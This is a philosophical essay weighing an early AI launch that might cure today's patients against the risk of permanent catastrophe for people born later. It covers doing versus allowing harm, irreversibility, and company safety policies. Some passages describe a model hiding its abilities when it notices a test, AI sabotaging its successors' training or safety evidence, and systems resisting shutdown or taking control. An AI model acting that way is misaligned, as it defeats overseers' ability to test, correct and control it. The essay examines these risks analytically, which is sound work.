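The cancer patient's complaint came out four times as strong as that of the woman born in 2090, because a ten-year pause would lower his chance of survival by 40 percentage points and an early launch would lower her chance of a good life by 10. That comparison leaves out where the two losses come from. The patient already has cancer, and a developer who waits doesn't make him sicker, whereas the woman is in danger from advanced AI only if somebody builds it.

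According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, harming someone is harder to justify than letting the same harm befall them. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, retell a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A man is driving his jeep to a beach where the tide is about to drown five people. He can get there in time only by a narrow track, where a walker can't get out of his way. Most people think he must not run her over, even though the five will die. If he could rescue either the five or the walker from drowning, he should rescue the five.

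### Does the difference matter?

James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath. Another plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. The second man seems just as wicked as the first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out several replies to the bath cases, including one by Warren Quinn. He took the doctrine to be about how much justification an act needs, not how much blame an unjustified act deserves. Police officers need less reason than a neighbour to enter a house without permission, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than a neighbour's. Neither man in the bath cases has any justification, so the cases can't show whether killing needs a stronger one than letting die. A developer who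 launches early to save patients does offer a justification.

Quinn also explained why harming should need more justification than allowing harm. If others could run a woman over whenever they would gain more than she would lose, she would have no real say over her own body. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't single out harming, since a rule that specially protected the upper half of the body would also give the woman some say. Fiona Woollard answers that a body belongs to someone only if other people may not damage it and may not demand its use whenever they need it. People therefore need both strong protection against harm and some freedom not to help. Her reasoning also applies to people born in 2090, because their bodies will belong to them too.

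Jonathan Bennett thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm had no moral weight. On his account, people make something happen if most of the other things they could have done would have avoided it. Someone who pours salt on a slug therefore kills it, while someone who leaves a slug in the path of a car lets it die, because most of the other things she could have done would also have left it there. It is hard to see why the number of alternatives should matter morally. Bennett thought killing seems worse mainly because it is usually easier to avoid. If he is right, the patient's complaint remains the stronger one, since a company can wait about as easily as it can launch.

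### Four acts

Foot held that people do harm when they start a harmful chain of events or keep one going. They merely allow harm when they fail to stop such a chain, or when they remove an obstacle that would have stopped it.

A company that launches a system which later ruins the world has done harm, because it started the events that led there, even if the outcome was uncertain. Similarly, a woman who adds small doses of poison to her husband's meals has killed him if he dies, even if there was a 20% chance that the poison wouldn't work. A more serious doubt is that the AI system would itself choose to do the damage, so the system might be responsible rather than the company. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that people say Hitler and Stalin killed millions, although both acted through others. Woollard thinks that how the doctrine applies to the designers of machines depends partly on conventions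 that don't exist yet. Developers who have publicly warned of the danger would struggle to use the lack of conventions as a defence.

Launching would also rescue the patients, so the developer would be doing good as well as harm, as the driver of the jeep does. Shelly Kagan concluded that anyone who condemns the driver must also hold that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them.

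A company that stops building AI lets the patients die but doesn't kill them. Stopping may involve shutting down data centres and cancelling contracts, but that activity doesn't seem to make it killing. In Jeff McMahan's example, a man learns that his accountant is about to sign away 10% of his income to save the people of a remote village, and he phones to prevent it. He only allows the villagers to die. McMahan holds that withdrawing help is merely allowing harm if the person withdrawing it also provided it, and it either hasn't begun to work or needs continuing effort. A company that abandons its own unfinished system meets these conditions. Quinn and Bennett would disagree, because they class all withdrawals of this kind as doing harm.

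A company also has duties about systems it has already released. Jason Hanna imagines someone who poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it that afternoon. Hanna thinks the poisoner must warn him, even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. Likewise, a company that discovers a danger in a system already in use should probably deal with it before assigning staff to work on cures.

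A state that bans others from building is harder to classify. In another of McMahan's cases, a man jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and his enemy snatches the net away. The enemy seems to have killed him. A ban also takes away help that someone else was providing, so by McMahan's conditions it harms the patients. Samuel Rickless thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, and that removing a net only allows the fall. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put such acts in a category of their own, harder to justify than failing to help but easier to justify than harming. Matthew Hanser thinks preventing a rescue is usually no worse than failing to help, but is worse if the means of rescue belonged to someone else, as they would here.

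The distinction between doing and allowing harm matters less if the rescue was itself wrong. If a police officer blocks the track before the jeep reaches the walker, the five people on the beach drown. They have no strong complaint against her, because the driver had no right to save them by running over the walker. A state could defend a ban on early launches in the same way if early launches are wrong. But the officer would have no such defence for also stopping a boat that endangered nobody, and a ban that covered cancer research that uses narrow AI would be much harder to justify to patients.

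A state that permits companies to build AI allows them to endanger future people. Allowing harm can still be a serious wrong, as when parents let their child starve, and protecting people from one another is a large part of a government's job. A state that funds the work or buys the systems takes part in it. Philosophers disagree about whether a state that lifts an existing ban does harm or allows it. Foot would say it allows harm by removing an obstacle. For Woollard, removing a barrier counts as doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim. Living citizens could say that a law protecting them is theirs, but it is less clear that a law can belong to people who don't exist yet.

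| Act | For patients who need a cure soon | For people born later | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company launches | Offers a rescue, with a risk of killing them | Does harm if catastrophe follows | Whether the AI's own choices shift responsibility |
| A company stops | Allows their deaths | Does them no harm, but leaves other dangers in place | Whether withdrawing one's own help is doing harm |
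| A state bans building | Prevents others from rescuing them | Protects them from that risk | Whether preventing a rescue is doing, allowing or neither |
| A state permits building | Lets others try to rescue them | Allows others to endanger them | Whether lifting a ban is doing harm |

### The deaths during a pause

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". At his figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause.

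Most non-consequentialists would say that a developer who pauses allows these deaths. People would be dying of cancer and old age even if no AI company had ever existed, and the company's only connection with their deaths is that it might have prevented some of them. Frances Kamm adds that someone whom others let die loses only the life he would have had with their help, while a murder victim loses life she would have had without any help from the killer. But allowed deaths still count against a pause because, as Bennett observed, being able to prevent a death is very different from having nothing to do with it.

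Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery obscures the distinction between doing and allowing harm, because the patient is risking his own life. The doctrine permits that, but it would forbid a surgeon from operating on a healthy stranger to cure another patient.

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes Bostrom's thought further and argues that extinction changes only when people die, since they were going to die anyway. The same could be said of any murder. Decker can accept this comparison more easily than most people, because he thinks death doesn't harm the dead. He also accuses opponents of AI of hypocrisy, because they drive to work and risk killing someone on the way. Hansson and Steigleder already answer that charge, because their defences of careful driving don't extend to a 20% risk of killing everyone. Decker says that people who argue about which numbers to accept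 have conceded the case to consequentialism. But arguing about numbers doesn't concede the case, because a rule against dangerous driving also depends on how great the danger is, and people can apply it without adding up everyone's benefits.

If the catastrophe is extinction, the number of deaths doesn't favour an early launch either. If a successful launch would save half of the 620 million, a launch with an 80% chance of success would save about 250 million people on average, but it would also add 800 million expected deaths from extinction. A developer who counts deaths should therefore wait, even if they think letting people die is as bad as killing them. The distinction between killing and letting die matters more when weighing one patient against one future person.

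### How much more would harming have to count?

The four-to-one comparison reverses only if harming counts more than four times as much as failing to help. The jeep case seems to support a higher figure. If it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and the weights simply multiply, killing counts more than five times as much as letting die.

The cases differ, though, because each person on the beach has as strong a complaint as the walker and together they outnumber her, whereas the patient is one person with more at stake than the woman. An ambulance driver is a closer comparison. Taking a shortcut would raise his passenger's chance of survival by 40 percentage points, but would also have a one-in-ten chance of killing a pedestrian. Over ten journeys, he would on average save four passengers and kill one pedestrian. Most people would tell him to take the longer road, even if he were making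 the journey only once.

The doctrine also has to apply to risks of harm, not only to certain harm. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, argues that it does. She holds that the reason against an act that will probably harm someone is stronger than the reason for an act that is just as likely to prevent an equal harm.

In another case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Many people think she may turn it, which suggests that killing one person isn't always worse than letting five die. Judith Thomson, who devised this version, later decided that turning the trolley was wrong. But even if it is permissible, the bystander only redirects an existing danger. An AI launch would create a new danger for the people of 2090, as the jeep driver does for the walker, rather than divert the patient's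 cancer towards them.

So a weight above four is plausible if a ruined life would be as bad for the woman as death would be for the patient. It is less certain if she has less at stake than he does. If a comfortable life under the control of AI were only a quarter as bad for her as his death is for him, harming would have to count more than sixteen times as much as allowing harm. On the ex post view, under which his complaint was eight times as strong even when the stakes were equal, it would have to count more than 32 times as much. The jeep case can't establish a figure that high. Nearly everyone also accepts some limit on constraints against harming. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* explains that a moderate believer in these constraints would allow killing one person to save billions. Philosophers have not agreed where the limit lies, and some doubt that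 any single number could express it, since Kagan questions whether moral factors add up so simply.

### Would the same rule forbid driving to the shops?

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a strong constraint against doing harm leads to absurd results. Their example is a woman who drives to the supermarket to buy milk. She briefly delays other drivers, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises an egg. Over the centuries, the people born as a result will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others, so her trip contributes to many deaths and saves many lives.

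MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the good and bad effects don't cancel out. They imagine a sealed box that contains a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who shakes the box gains a dollar. A result below the average saves a life, and any other result kills someone. People who accept the constraint against doing harm should refuse to shake the box, because the chance of saving one person doesn't make up for the chance of killing another. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, explain that, on this argument, doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm. Driving to the supermarket is like shaking the box, but if the woman sits still at home, she merely allows whatever happens later. The constraint therefore seems to require people to do as little as possible.

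If the argument works, a developer can say that a constraint against doing harm that forbids even buying milk is no guide to launching AI. One reply is that people needn't consider effects they can't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that there is no single probability below which effects stop mattering. Someone might reasonably ignore a tiny chance that pressing a button will kill one person, but should reconsider on learning that the same chance applies to a million people. A long and obscure chain of causes doesn't excuse the person who presses the button either. If pressing a button on a magician's box kills a man in the front row, whoever pressed it has killed him, even if the box works through millions of unknown mechanisms.

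Unruh also argues that neither distance nor ignorance is enough of an excuse. She describes someone who can spill an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually poison the water. He doesn't know when or how badly, but he still has a strong reason not to spill it. She thinks people may impose trivial risks as part of everyday life, since otherwise they could not cook or drive. But that permission doesn't cover the supermarket case, where the distant deaths are almost certain.

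Unruh's solution depends on whether an act, judged beforehand, raises anyone's risk. A woman who balances a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge endangers the drivers below. If she instead swaps a rock already there for another that is just as likely to fall, she may change who is hit, but she doesn't raise any driver's risk. Driving to the supermarket is like swapping the rocks, because for any given person born two hundred years from now, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. Unruh concludes that the constraint gives little or no reason against such acts.

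MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that equal or better prospects can make harming people acceptable. They use Kamm's example of an ambulance whose AI stops the brakes from working whenever running over a pedestrian would save more passengers. Everyone in the town might be safer on average with this ambulance, but it still seems wrong to buy it. Unruh replies that the constraint against doing harm applies to each kind of harm separately. A company whose product increases the risk of one cancer and reduces the risk of another still harms people, even if their overall health is no worse. In the same way, the ambulance makes people more likely to be run over, although it also makes them more likely to survive an accident. This answer is convincing, though it requires a way to decide when two harms are of the same kind.

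None of this excuses a launch with a foreseen risk. An early launch raises the risk to people living in 2090, like putting a rock on an empty rail that a train will use later. If AI also made pandemics less likely, that would be like reducing one cancer while increasing another. The permission to impose trivial risks doesn't apply either, because the risk is large and a developer can live an ordinary life without imposing it.

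MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. They think people can escape paralysis by devoting their lives to improving the very long-term future, for instance by making extinction less likely. At Ord's estimate of the dangers other than AI, waiting ten years protects that future better than launching now, which weakens any claim by a developer to be improving it by launching now.

### "Someone else would build it"

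Developers who accept all this can still argue that stopping would achieve nothing. Coxon feared that this reasoning would keep companies from slowing down, and Irving thinks they exaggerate it.

Doing harm doesn't become allowing it just because someone else would have done the same. Howard-Snyder imagines Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner, and it is no defence that Hans would have done so. In a commercial example from MacAskill and Mogensen, a dealer should refuse to sell weapons to a dictator who wants them to murder civilians, even though the dictator will then go to a less scrupulous dealer.

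But it can matter that the victim would have suffered the same harm anyway. Unruh cites Woollard's view that harming someone is much easier to justify if it doesn't leave them worse off. If a murderer is certain to kill a man, killing the man first seems less wrong when it saves another person's life. A company that hopes to cure the sick has a similar purpose and the arms dealer doesn't, so the company has a stronger excuse, provided that the harm really would have happened anyway. People can rarely know this. Unruh points out that someone who shoots a doomed victim also removes whatever chance the victim had of escaping. A rival company might run out of money or fail to build its system, or a government might stop it after a frightening accident.

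The excuse that a rival would launch anyway also weakens the patient's complaint, because the rival's system might cure him. Suppose there is a 70% chance that, if one company pauses, a rival will immediately launch a similar system with the same 20% risk. The company's launch then adds three percentage points to the woman's risk instead of ten, and its pause lowers the patient's chance of survival by 12 points instead of 40. His complaint is still four times as strong as hers. A company that discounts the harm it does because of its rivals must therefore also discount the lives it would save.

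A company has a better argument for launching now if its system would be safer than the rival's. If its launch would carry a 20% risk now or 10% after a pause, and the rival's would carry 30%, launching now is safer for future people when the rival is more than 50% likely to launch during a pause. At exactly 50%, the average risk from pausing is also 20%. If the rival's risk were 25%, the company would need to be more than two-thirds sure that the rival would launch. These calculations assume that the first launch prevents the second. If both systems were launched and the 20% and 30% risks were independent, the total risk would be 44%.

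Every leading company can argue that if it paused, less safe rivals would carry on, but most of them must be wrong about being the safest. By predicting that the others will continue, they also help make that happen. Five companies might each be willing to stop if the others did. Each could then correctly say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, yet together they would create the whole danger. Similarly, a firing squad kills the prisoner even though he would still die without any one soldier's shot.

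In another of Howard-Snyder's cases, an assassin shoots a man whom he knows a second assassin would otherwise have shot. He also knows that he could stop the second assassin. This makes his excuse much weaker, because he could have saved the victim. A company may have a similar option if it can help bring about a law or treaty that binds its rivals. It can't do this alone, and it might fail. But a company that says it would stop if its rivals did, and then opposes a rule that would stop them all, can't use those rivals as an excuse.

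## Is it a separate wrong that the damage could not be undone?

If a company poisons a river, a court can order it to stop, clean the water and pay the people who fished there. After a permanent catastrophe, nobody could do any of this for the woman born in 2090. She already has a complaint about how much she would lose and who put her in danger. If the impossibility of repair is a further wrong to her, it strengthens the case against an early launch, but if it only makes her loss larger, counting it separately would count part of that loss twice.

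### What counts as irreversible

Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back. Anyone who gives irreversibility moral weight therefore needs a narrower definition of it.

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or also evaluative. Burning a letter is irreversible in the thermodynamic sense because nobody can unburn it, whatever they spend. In the medical sense, a paralysed leg may be incurable only until surgeons learn more. Economists call an investment irreversible if the investor can't recover the money, as with the cost of an advertising campaign.

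Whether damage can be undone often depends on the price, and Sunstein describes a continuum, since people can bring back a lost forest if they pay enough. By the definition used here, it depends on what later people could do. Survivors of a collapse might be unable to rebuild something that today's engineers could replace in a decade. Shue (2017), in *Climate dreaming*, uses a looser standard for climate change. He calls any change that lasts for many centuries permanent, even though a melted ice sheet may form again after thousands of years, because a recovery that late would help nobody whose interests people can now take into account. By his standard, a collapse that took five hundred years to repair would be permanent.

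Sunstein adds that some losses matter because the thing lost was unique. Money would not make up for the extinction of tigers, and an artificial watercourse does not replace a wild river. He doesn't conclude that such things are infinitely valuable, since there is a limit to what people will give up to protect them.

It is hard to show in advance that a catastrophe would be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure to recover by some chosen date doesn't prove permanence, and anyone who claims that a loss is irreversible has to explain why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed. The explanation is obvious for extinction, and there is a fairly good one for a loss of control, since a system that had taken power might stop people from taking it back. Collapse is the hardest case, because survivors might rebuild after a thousand years.

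The same paper calculates the risk of a permanent catastrophe by multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that no recovery follows. In the invented choice, the early launch has a 25% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance that the catastrophe would be permanent, which gives a transition risk of 20%. Since that figure already includes permanence, a critic who wants to object to permanence a second time needs a separate reason.

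### Why waiting can be worth paying for

Economists have a reason for caution about irreversible steps. Sunstein retells an example that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published in 1974, about a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to loggers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that logging is worth $70 million, and that keeping the forest is equally likely to be worth $100 million, if visitors come, or $20 million, if they don't. Keeping it is worth $60 million on average, so logging looks better.

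But suppose the authorities will know in a year whether visitors will come. If they wait, they can keep the forest in the good case and log it in the bad one, which is worth $85 million on average. Even if the delay costs $5 million, waiting beats logging now by $10 million. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open while learning more "option value". The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year, showing that people who treat their average forecast as certain take irreversible steps too readily, as the authorities would if they relied on the figure of $60 million.

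Fisher later named three conditions for option value: uncertainty about costs and benefits, a prospect of learning more with time, and at least one irreversible choice. Whether an AI launch meets all three depends on what people would learn during a pause. Suppose the 20% risk is an average, because the training method is equally likely to be fairly sound, with a 5% risk, or badly flawed, with a 35% risk. If a year of tests would show which it was, and the developer then launched only a sound system, the overall risk would fall to 2.5%. If researchers learned nothing from the tests, waiting would have no option value.

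The value of keeping an option open is a reason to decide well, but someone can ignore it without wronging anybody. A castaway who burns his only boat for warmth on the first night gives up an option he may badly need, but he is only being foolish. The calculation is also the same whoever owns the option, so a firm could use it to choose the most profitable launch date while ignoring everyone born later. If the firm's choice wrongs those people, it does so because of how it affects them, not because the date was bad for the firm.

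### Two launches with the same victims

To test whether irreversibility is a wrong by itself, imagine two AI launches that have the same chance of ending human control, and both do end it. AI systems run the world, and people have plenty to eat but decide nothing important. In both cases, the same people lead the same lives for 300 years, until an asteroid kills everyone. After the first launch, people could take back control at any time by switching the systems off and living through ten hard years without them, but every generation debates it and decides against it. After the second, nothing anyone does can shut the systems down.

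The example includes the asteroid so that the harm lasts equally long in both cases. Without it, the disaster that nobody can repair would usually last longer and harm more people, which is a very good reason to fear it more but concerns the size of the harm. Anyone who judges only by how well people's lives go must therefore call the launches equally bad. Many people will still feel that those without a switch have a further complaint.

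### Payment and correction

Perhaps they can complain that nobody could ever compensate them. But money can sometimes make up for an irreversible loss. Jeb, the farmer under the flight path, will never get his arm back, yet Endörfer's example assumes that $500,000 would fully make up for it. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that sometimes a loss can be remedied only in part, or outsiders can't tell whether the remedy is enough.

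When compensation is impossible, the victims have lost a remedy. This weakens the developer's defence, because ordinary risk-takers can promise to replace what they break, as Steigleder's coffee drinker can with a borrowed book. But a weaker defence is not a separate wrong. The comparison with taking on a debt one knows one can never repay doesn't show otherwise, because such a borrower wrongs the lender by deceiving her, and a developer has not persuaded later people to lend anything.

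They might complain instead that nobody could correct the mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that after an existential catastrophe humanity could not learn from its error and build better safeguards. Engineers rely heavily on such learning. Before car makers introduced airbags on a large scale around 1990, they tested them in simulated crashes with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. The airbags still injured a considerable number of people, though mostly slightly. Engineers then studied real accidents and greatly reduced the injuries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If an AI developer's first serious failure ends human control, the developer cannot use what it learns to prevent the next one.

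The launch therefore has to go right the first time, which is a good reason to distrust low estimates of the risk. But once the estimate allows for this, the lack of correction is not a separate wrong. In the test case, both groups faced the same chance of disaster, and neither corrected it.

Some plans to repair damage later fail because the damage becomes irreversible first. Shue cites a count in which 101 of 116 scenarios for keeping global warming below 2°C relied on removing large amounts of carbon from the air in the second half of the century. He objects that removing the carbon would not stop an ice sheet from melting once it had passed its tipping point. A company that launches now and expects more capable AI to fix the flaws later takes a similar risk. If its first system has taken control by then, people may be unable to install the fixes.

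### The power to decide

The two groups in the test lead identical lives, but only the people with the switch have a say in whether to continue. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to talk to, and locked in. He wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays. He has lost nothing he wanted, but he isn't free to leave, and whoever locked the door seems to have wronged him. People without a switch have the same objection, even if they would never have used one.

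Later people's objection to losing self-government is separate from any complaint about harm, because making their lives better doesn't answer it. If a man takes over his sister's bank account against her will, she can object even if he invests her money better than she did. A developer therefore couldn't make up for the loss by giving later people longer lives and better medicine.

But every generation permanently closes off some choices for later ones. Nobody today can see a living dodo or decide where to found London, and the choice of London's site wrongs nobody. If permanently removing an option were always wrong, it would be hard to justify building a motorway. The wrong in the test case is that the launch takes away people's general power to choose, whereas Londoners can still move the roads, change the laws or leave.

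Giving up options can be wise. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, and Sunstein compares this to a society that binds itself with a constitution. But Ulysses consented, and his sailors untied him afterwards. An AI launch that ended human control would bind people who had never agreed to it, and nobody could release them.

A tyrant who rules for thirty years also denies people a say, so this wrong doesn't require a permanent disaster. But his subjects can resist, and they or their children may win. The people who can switch the AI off are under its rule only as long as they put up with it. If people have no way out, their subjection is complete and passes to every later generation. So irreversibility adds to the wrong here, because it is part of what makes people powerless.

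This objection applies most clearly to a loss of control to AI. Survivors of a collapse could still govern themselves, though with few good choices, and extinction would leave no later people to be powerless. The woman born in 2090 has the weakest complaint about harm if she lives comfortably under AI control, but she could still raise this objection because it doesn't depend on her comfort. The objection alone probably can't outweigh a large chance of saving the cancer patient's life, since most people would rather live under a permanent guardian than die.

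### Nobody left to answer to

After extinction there would be no courts, no newspapers and no one left to blame the developer. The developer would escape justice, but a murderer who is never caught does no greater wrong to his victim than one who goes to prison. Extinction would again remove a remedy, which society can replace by acting before anyone is harmed.

McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, proposes adding to international criminal law an offence called postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She compares it to drunk driving, for which the police can charge a driver who has hit nobody. Following the legal philosopher Antony Duff, she holds that people are always responsible to someone. Those who endanger humanity would be answerable to future people and to people alive now, who owe it to one another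 to preserve just institutions. The duty to the living avoids the puzzles about people who may never exist.

On McKinnon's account, conduct isn't criminal merely because its result is irreversible. She considers arguments that extinction would be bad because it would end the growth of knowledge, or because people's present projects depend on others living after them, and concludes that such losses probably lie outside international criminal law. Her argument rests instead on human security, meaning people's dependable access to such things as food, health and safety from violence. She allows that a tyrannical world government could damage human security on a similar scale. If most people freely decided to have no more children, humanity would dwindle towards extinction, but she denies that they would be violating anyone's right to security.

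Applying the offence to AI would be difficult. McKinnon adopts Shue's view that people should act against a possible disaster without a precise probability if the losses would be massive, prevention would not cost too much, and the disaster has passed a "threshold likelihood", meaning that its mechanism is well understood and the conditions for it are building up. Shue's example is the Totten Glacier in East Antarctica, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by at least 3.5 metres. Scientists measured warm water flowing in underneath it. In 2017 McKinnon put AI among the dangers with far less evidence or reliable theory behind them. The Hugging Face attack is newer evidence, but it is not evidence of a permanent takeover.

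She also concedes that a new crime might lead powerful people to hide what they were doing, which could increase the danger. The offence she proposes would not cover a takeover that left everyone alive and secure, because that would not count as near extinction. It would therefore miss the case in which permanence adds a wrong of its own.

### Jonas's ban

Hans Jonas took a stricter view in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He held that an individual may risk his own life, and that a statesman may in an extreme case risk his country's survival to avert a terrible evil, but that nobody may stake the existence of humanity as a whole, including for the sake of progress. Jonas also denied that humanity has any right to commit suicide, so on his view a unanimous vote for the launch would not make it permissible. He could hardly accept the mass childlessness that McKinnon tolerates.

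*The Threat of Extinction and the Value of Humanity* (2024) explains that Jonas's duty rests on responsibility, rather than on a need to create happy people or on humanity's value as an end in itself. On his view responsibility has to renew itself, which means roughly that people who can take responsibility must make sure that others who can do so will exist after them. This gives Jonas a reason, which contractualists lack, why extinction would be wrong even though no future person could complain of it. For him the end of humanity is a distinct wrong, though not one done to any particular later person.

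Taken literally, the ban would be hard to obey. It rules out both launches in the invented choice, and it would also rule out a launch with a one-in-a-billion risk unless the danger of doing nothing counts too. For uncertain cases, Jonas advised a "heuristics of fear", which *Metis AI* (2026) summarises as giving catastrophic outcomes disproportionate weight when the consequences are irreversible. That works well when only one choice could end in disaster. But if a pandemic could also end humanity during a pause, people still have to compare the risks. Using Ord's estimate of the dangers other than AI, the comparison still favours the ten-year pause.

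### Every death is irreversible

The cancer patient has a strong reply to all this. A government can end a pause, but it can't bring back the people who died during it. Nobody can compensate the dead patient or correct the mistake for him. He can't hold anyone to account, and he has lost all power over his own affairs.

Shue (2015) argues that uncertainty can be a reason to act because missed opportunities can never be recovered. He was writing about cutting emissions, but a patient could make the same argument about the chance of a cure.

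Sunstein treats irreversibility, in its everyday sense, as something that makes a serious loss more serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody takes special precautions to save wisdom teeth. Irreversibility makes a serious loss worse for both the patient and the woman born in 2090. In climate policy, avoiding one irreversible harm can create the risk of another, because cutting fossil fuel use may lead countries to build more nuclear plants, which carry irreversible dangers of their own. *On the Permissibility (Or Otherwise) of Negative Emissions* makes a similar point against the view that relying on carbon removal is always unjust. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require more of that risky technology, while allowing 2°C would require less but do more damage to the climate. The paper concludes that such technology could be part of a minimally just response.

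So a developer who pauses can't dismiss the patient by saying that only the launch is irreversible. The remaining difference is between doing and allowing harm, since a launch that ended human control would itself take away later people's power over their lives. For everyone else, there is also the difference that society can end a pause it regrets but may have no way back from a failed launch. This gives the survivors a good reason to prefer the pause, but being able to end it later doesn't help the patient.

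### No voice and no gain

Shue imagines someone offering a man £750 to put one bullet in a six-shot revolver, spin the chambers, hold the gun to a sleeping stranger's head and pull the trigger. The stranger hasn't agreed and has nothing to gain, and if the gun fires the man can't compensate her. Shue thinks this would be outrageous even if the gun didn't fire. He uses the example to condemn people who avoid the modest cost of cutting emissions by passing the risk of irreversible damage to later generations.

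The stranger's chance of being shot is about 17%, slightly less than the transition risk of the early launch. She is in a similar position to the woman born in 2090, who has no vote on the launch and would gain almost nothing from having AI ten years sooner. The man with the gun is much more like an investor who wants an early return than the cancer patient, who stands to gain years of life.

If the gun fired something that left only a bruise, the man would still wrong the stranger, because he would be using her for his own profit without asking. The irreversibility of death makes his act far worse, but the act would be wrong without it.

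An irreversible risk can be acceptable when the person exposed has a say in it or stands to gain from it, as in dangerous surgery. Someone with no say and nothing to gain can sometimes still undo what others did to her, but the woman born in 2090 could not undo a permanent catastrophe. A developer would have no justification to offer her for the extra ten percentage points of risk, and would have to rely entirely on the claims of other people, such as patients who need a cure soon.

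An AI launch that later people could reverse would still endanger them without their consent, but it would leave them some control over the result. A developer who claims that a launch is reversible would need good evidence that people could still shut the system down once it was capable of resisting.

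## Do present laws and company policies protect people not yet born?

Someone born in 2090 can't sue, vote or strike over a decision made in 2026, so she depends on rules that living people write and keep. The arguments so far suggest four conditions for exposing her to a risk of permanent catastrophe. She should stand to gain from the risk being taken, somebody should be able to speak for her, the people in charge should make the risk as low as they can, and they should say in advance how much risk would make them stop.

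### The first nuclear test

During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, there was a fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen in the air fuse, and that each reaction might then set off others. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, dismissed the idea at once. Arthur Compton, another senior physicist, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

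The physicists answered the question by calculating whether fusing nitrogen would release more energy than the hot air would radiate away. Where they were unsure of a number, they assumed the most dangerous value. The losses always came out larger, though the margin narrowed at extreme temperatures that no bomb they were considering could reach. Bethe said in a 1991 interview that the work "put the question really at rest", according to undefined314, a Physics Forums user who had looked at the transcript. The three physicists who wrote up the work were more cautious, and their report, finished in 1946, a year after the test, still asked for more research.

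Compton seems to have had a limit in mind. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959, after interviewing him, that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe objected that there had never been any such odds, because ignition was impossible. If Buck's figure is right, Compton would have accepted up to about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. The safer launch in the hypothetical choice has a 10% risk, more than 30,000 times his limit.

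The physicists therefore met two of the conditions fairly well. They worked to rule out the danger before the test, and at least one of them had a limit on the risk he would accept. But a few scientists and officials made the decision in secret for everyone else. Germany had also surrendered two months before the July 1945 test, which removed one reason for taking any risk.

AI developers have no equation that could rule out a catastrophe. Häggström compares the 1946 report with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, called for further research, and released it. Developers rely on tests of what a model can do, and Häggström points out that no finite set of tests covers every situation the model will meet. Unlike the nitrogen in the 1946 report, a capable model might also notice a test and hide its abilities,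 so the results are trustworthy only if the model isn't deceptive, which is part of what the testers want to find out.

### What the companies promise

Companies set their own rules in documents they call safety frameworks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July covers the most severe harms from AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", so it applies to permanent catastrophe. The policy is voluntary, and it does not set an acceptable probability of catastrophe or mention future generations.

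Anthropic comes closest to addressing later people's interests in a passage about sabotage. It thinks developers should make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, a system that helps to build its successors might tamper with their training, or with the evidence about their safety, without anyone noticing. People born in 2090 could suffer the consequences. But this is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations if its rivals don't.

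Anthropic promised more in its first policy, published in September 2023, which said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and, Firstpost reports, blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

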